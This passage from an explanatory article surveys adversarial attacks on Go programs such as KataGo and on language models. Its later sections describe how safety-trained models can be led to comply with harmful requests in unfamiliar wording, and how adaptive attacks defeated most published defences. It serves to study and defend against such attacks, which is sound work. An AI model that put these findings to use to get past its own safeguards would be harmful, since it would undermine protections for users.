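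At 256 visits, each defender learned to win more than 95% of its games against the adversary it trained against, and it usually beat all the earlier adversaries too. But it rarely won every game, even though these adversaries played very weak Go. Each new adversary found a variation that worked, usually by changing the size or position of the ring or the stones inside it. People barely notice these differences and can defend against all the variations in the same way. The networks appear to have learned something much narrower than this general rule.

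To test the final defender, Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary that had not taken part in the nine rounds. They again started from the early version that didn't use rings, but this time the adversary learned to build them. It won 81% of games at 512 visits.

The adversary used less than 5% of the defender's compute, but the defender's total includes all of KataGo's original training. Training the final defender from its starting network took about 6,600 GPU-days. Training the new adversary took 1,401 GPU-days, or about 21% of that additional compute.

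This adversary won only 4% of games when the defender had 4,096 visits, and further training did not seem to help. So the defence made attacks harder, at least when the defender had time to search, but not impossible, since the adversary from the ninth round still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

The defence also made the network weaker at ordinary Go. The undefended network won 66% of games against the final defender when both used 4,096 visits. Adversarially trained image classifiers similarly lose accuracy on unaltered images. A network of fixed size trained partly on unusual games may well face this trade-off, though a perfect Go player wouldn't.

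Nine rounds may also be too few, and the results don't rule out that a program trained on many more variations would be robust. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defender against them, so Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster attack methods could make much more extensive training practical. Wu is less optimistic. He points out that even ordinary capturing fights differ in the number and type of eyes, the number of empty points around each group, and the number of groups involved. These features combine in so many ways that training can fix most cases and still leave some unusual arrangement in which the program fails.

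### Replacing the convolutional network

The early programs vulnerable to the attack all seem to have used convolutional networks, which combine information from nearby points and pass it across the board layer by layer. One possible explanation was that such a network learns a local test for whether a group is safe, and that this test fails when the group forms a large ring. A transformer, by contrast, can compare distant points directly.

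Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a 16-layer vision transformer entirely on games it played against itself. It was weaker than a convolutional network given the same time per move, but it beat professional players in two of three games. They estimate that it reaches the level of top humans at 32,768 visits.

The original adversary, which had trained only against a convolutional network, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. Even that is more than expected, because this adversary loses to human amateurs and should almost never beat a strong program. After retraining, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again with rings. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11, so the difficulty doesn't come only from passing information over long distances.

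KataGo is further evidence against a purely local explanation. Wu had added simple mechanisms that let its network combine information from the whole board within a single layer. These mechanisms made the program much stronger, but it was still vulnerable.

The transformer had only 563 GPU-days of training, less than 3% of what the original KataGo network received. Retraining the adversary took about 410 GPU-days, nearly three-quarters as much as training the transformer. The experiment shows that transformers can have this weakness, but a fully trained one might be harder to beat. Tseng and colleagues also leave open whether a much deeper transformer would avoid the weakness.

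In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) found a larger effect of architecture. They compared a ten-block convolutional network with a network of the same depth in which three blocks were transformer blocks. Both learned from the same million games between strong human players. The networks then played the original adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring.

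The convolutional network lost 70.4% of these games, and the mixed network lost 23.9%. The mixed network also predicted more accurately which player would end up controlling each point. In a separate test, the researchers trained a small additional output on each network to predict the results of ladders, which are long zigzag chases across the board. The mixed network predicted 80% of them correctly, compared with 59% for the convolutional network.

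So architecture can affect how well a network recognizes shapes that span the board. But Ju and colleagues tested only the original adversary and did not train a new one against the mixed network. The seeded version of KataGo passed this kind of test almost perfectly and then lost to retrained adversaries. Transformers that looked more robust than convolutional networks on images also lost most of their advantage in fairer tests.

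### Does self-play explore too little?

Convolutional networks are not the sole cause, so Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. In self-play, the program's only opponent has the same strength and habits. If neither side tries to build rings, neither learns how to punish a badly defended one, and building them never becomes worthwhile. The program can then keep a wrong rule for judging groups through millions of games.

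Three observations fit this explanation. The weakness occurs in several programs trained in similar ways, including the transformer. Wu confirms that rings are very rare in the training games. When developers add rings by hand, KataGo learns to judge most of them correctly.

Ju and colleagues' convolutional network learned from human games, not self-play, and still lost about 70% of its games against the adversary, so self-play is not necessary for the weakness. Both kinds of training data probably contain few of these rings, because sensible players, human or machine, seldom produce them. If so, the cause is the narrow range of positions in the data, and self-play is only one way to produce such data.

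Rarity alone doesn't fully explain KataGo's failures either. People learn to handle rings of stones from a few examples, but KataGo trained on many of them for more than a year and still failed on new variations. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that the cause may be deep learning in general.

No experiment has yet isolated the effect of self-play by changing only the opponents a network trains against. Researchers could train two identical networks for the same number of games, one against itself and the other against a varied population of opponents, some of them rewarded for finding its mistakes, and then train a new adversary against each. Tseng and colleagues mention training methods of this kind and a different approach that worked well for the board game Stratego, but they tested neither on Go.

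### KataGo since these experiments

The problem is described as "still unsolved" in Wu's interview, which Go Magic published in March 2026. He says KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that nobody knows how to make a network reliable on all of them. The interview may predate the article, since the host describes the original attack as a year or two old.

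KataGo has also adopted transformers. *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports that KataGo's new transformer networks are significantly stronger at essentially the same speed and misread complicated fights less often. These networks would be a much better test of architecture than Tseng and colleagues' small transformer. Their greater strength is not evidence of robustness, because the original KataGo was already superhuman when it lost. The test would require training a new adversary against one of the transformer networks.

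### Language models and the space of possible text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible sequences of 20 tokens. Ten trillion tokens of training text contain at most about 10^13 of these sequences. Safety training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, uses far fewer examples. A model can therefore learn to decline a request in familiar wording but still comply with the same request in an unfamiliar form.

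This only loosely resembles the missing-data explanation for images. Image researchers can limit each pixel's change to 8/255 and assume that the correct label stays the same. Text has no agreed equivalent, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it. Text also lacks small intermediate steps, since each token is a separate item in the vocabulary.

This also means that adversarial training on text takes a lot of computation. The gradient shows how to change every pixel of an image slightly, but with text, a program has to repeatedly try replacing tokens and check the effect for each training example.

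### Perturbing the numbers inside the model

Two methods from 2024 avoid this search. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and these numbers can be changed by small amounts. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* perturbed the embeddings in the direction that made a harmful answer more likely, then trained the model to decline anyway. To keep the model useful, it also trained on ordinary requests or used a loss that served the same purpose. The resulting models were substantially more robust to attacks made of real text, although the training had not included any.

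This result is surprising if adversarial training works only by covering the inputs an attacker can produce. Almost no perturbed embedding corresponds to a real token, so an attacker who can only type text can never produce those inputs. Training on them must have changed how the model responds to real text. Similarly, adversarially trained image classifiers are often correct well outside the small balls around their training images.

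In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed the signals between a model's layers instead. Many different prompts may lead to similar internal states, so one internal perturbation can stand in for prompts that nobody has found. Their method outperformed an earlier defence that searched for adversarial text, and it used orders of magnitude less computation. Tseng and colleagues suggest the same approach for Go, where finding attacks took the most computation of any part of the defence.

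Later tests of language-model defences in general were less encouraging. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences of various kinds. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The defended versions of KataGo also did well against the known attack but poorly against an attacker who adapted to them.

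### Larger language models

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe et al., 2025) compared language models of many sizes on classification tasks such as spam detection. Larger models were not consistently more robust without adversarial training. When adversarially trained, larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation in total because each example took more computation to process.

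Howe and colleagues also compared how much attackers and defenders benefit from additional computation. Attackers benefited more at every model size studied, but the gap narrowed as models grew, so the researchers think defenders of sufficiently large models might eventually have the advantage. They are extrapolating from classification tasks, where every input has one correct label. For a chat model, the correct response also depends on whether a request is harmful, and people disagree about some requests.
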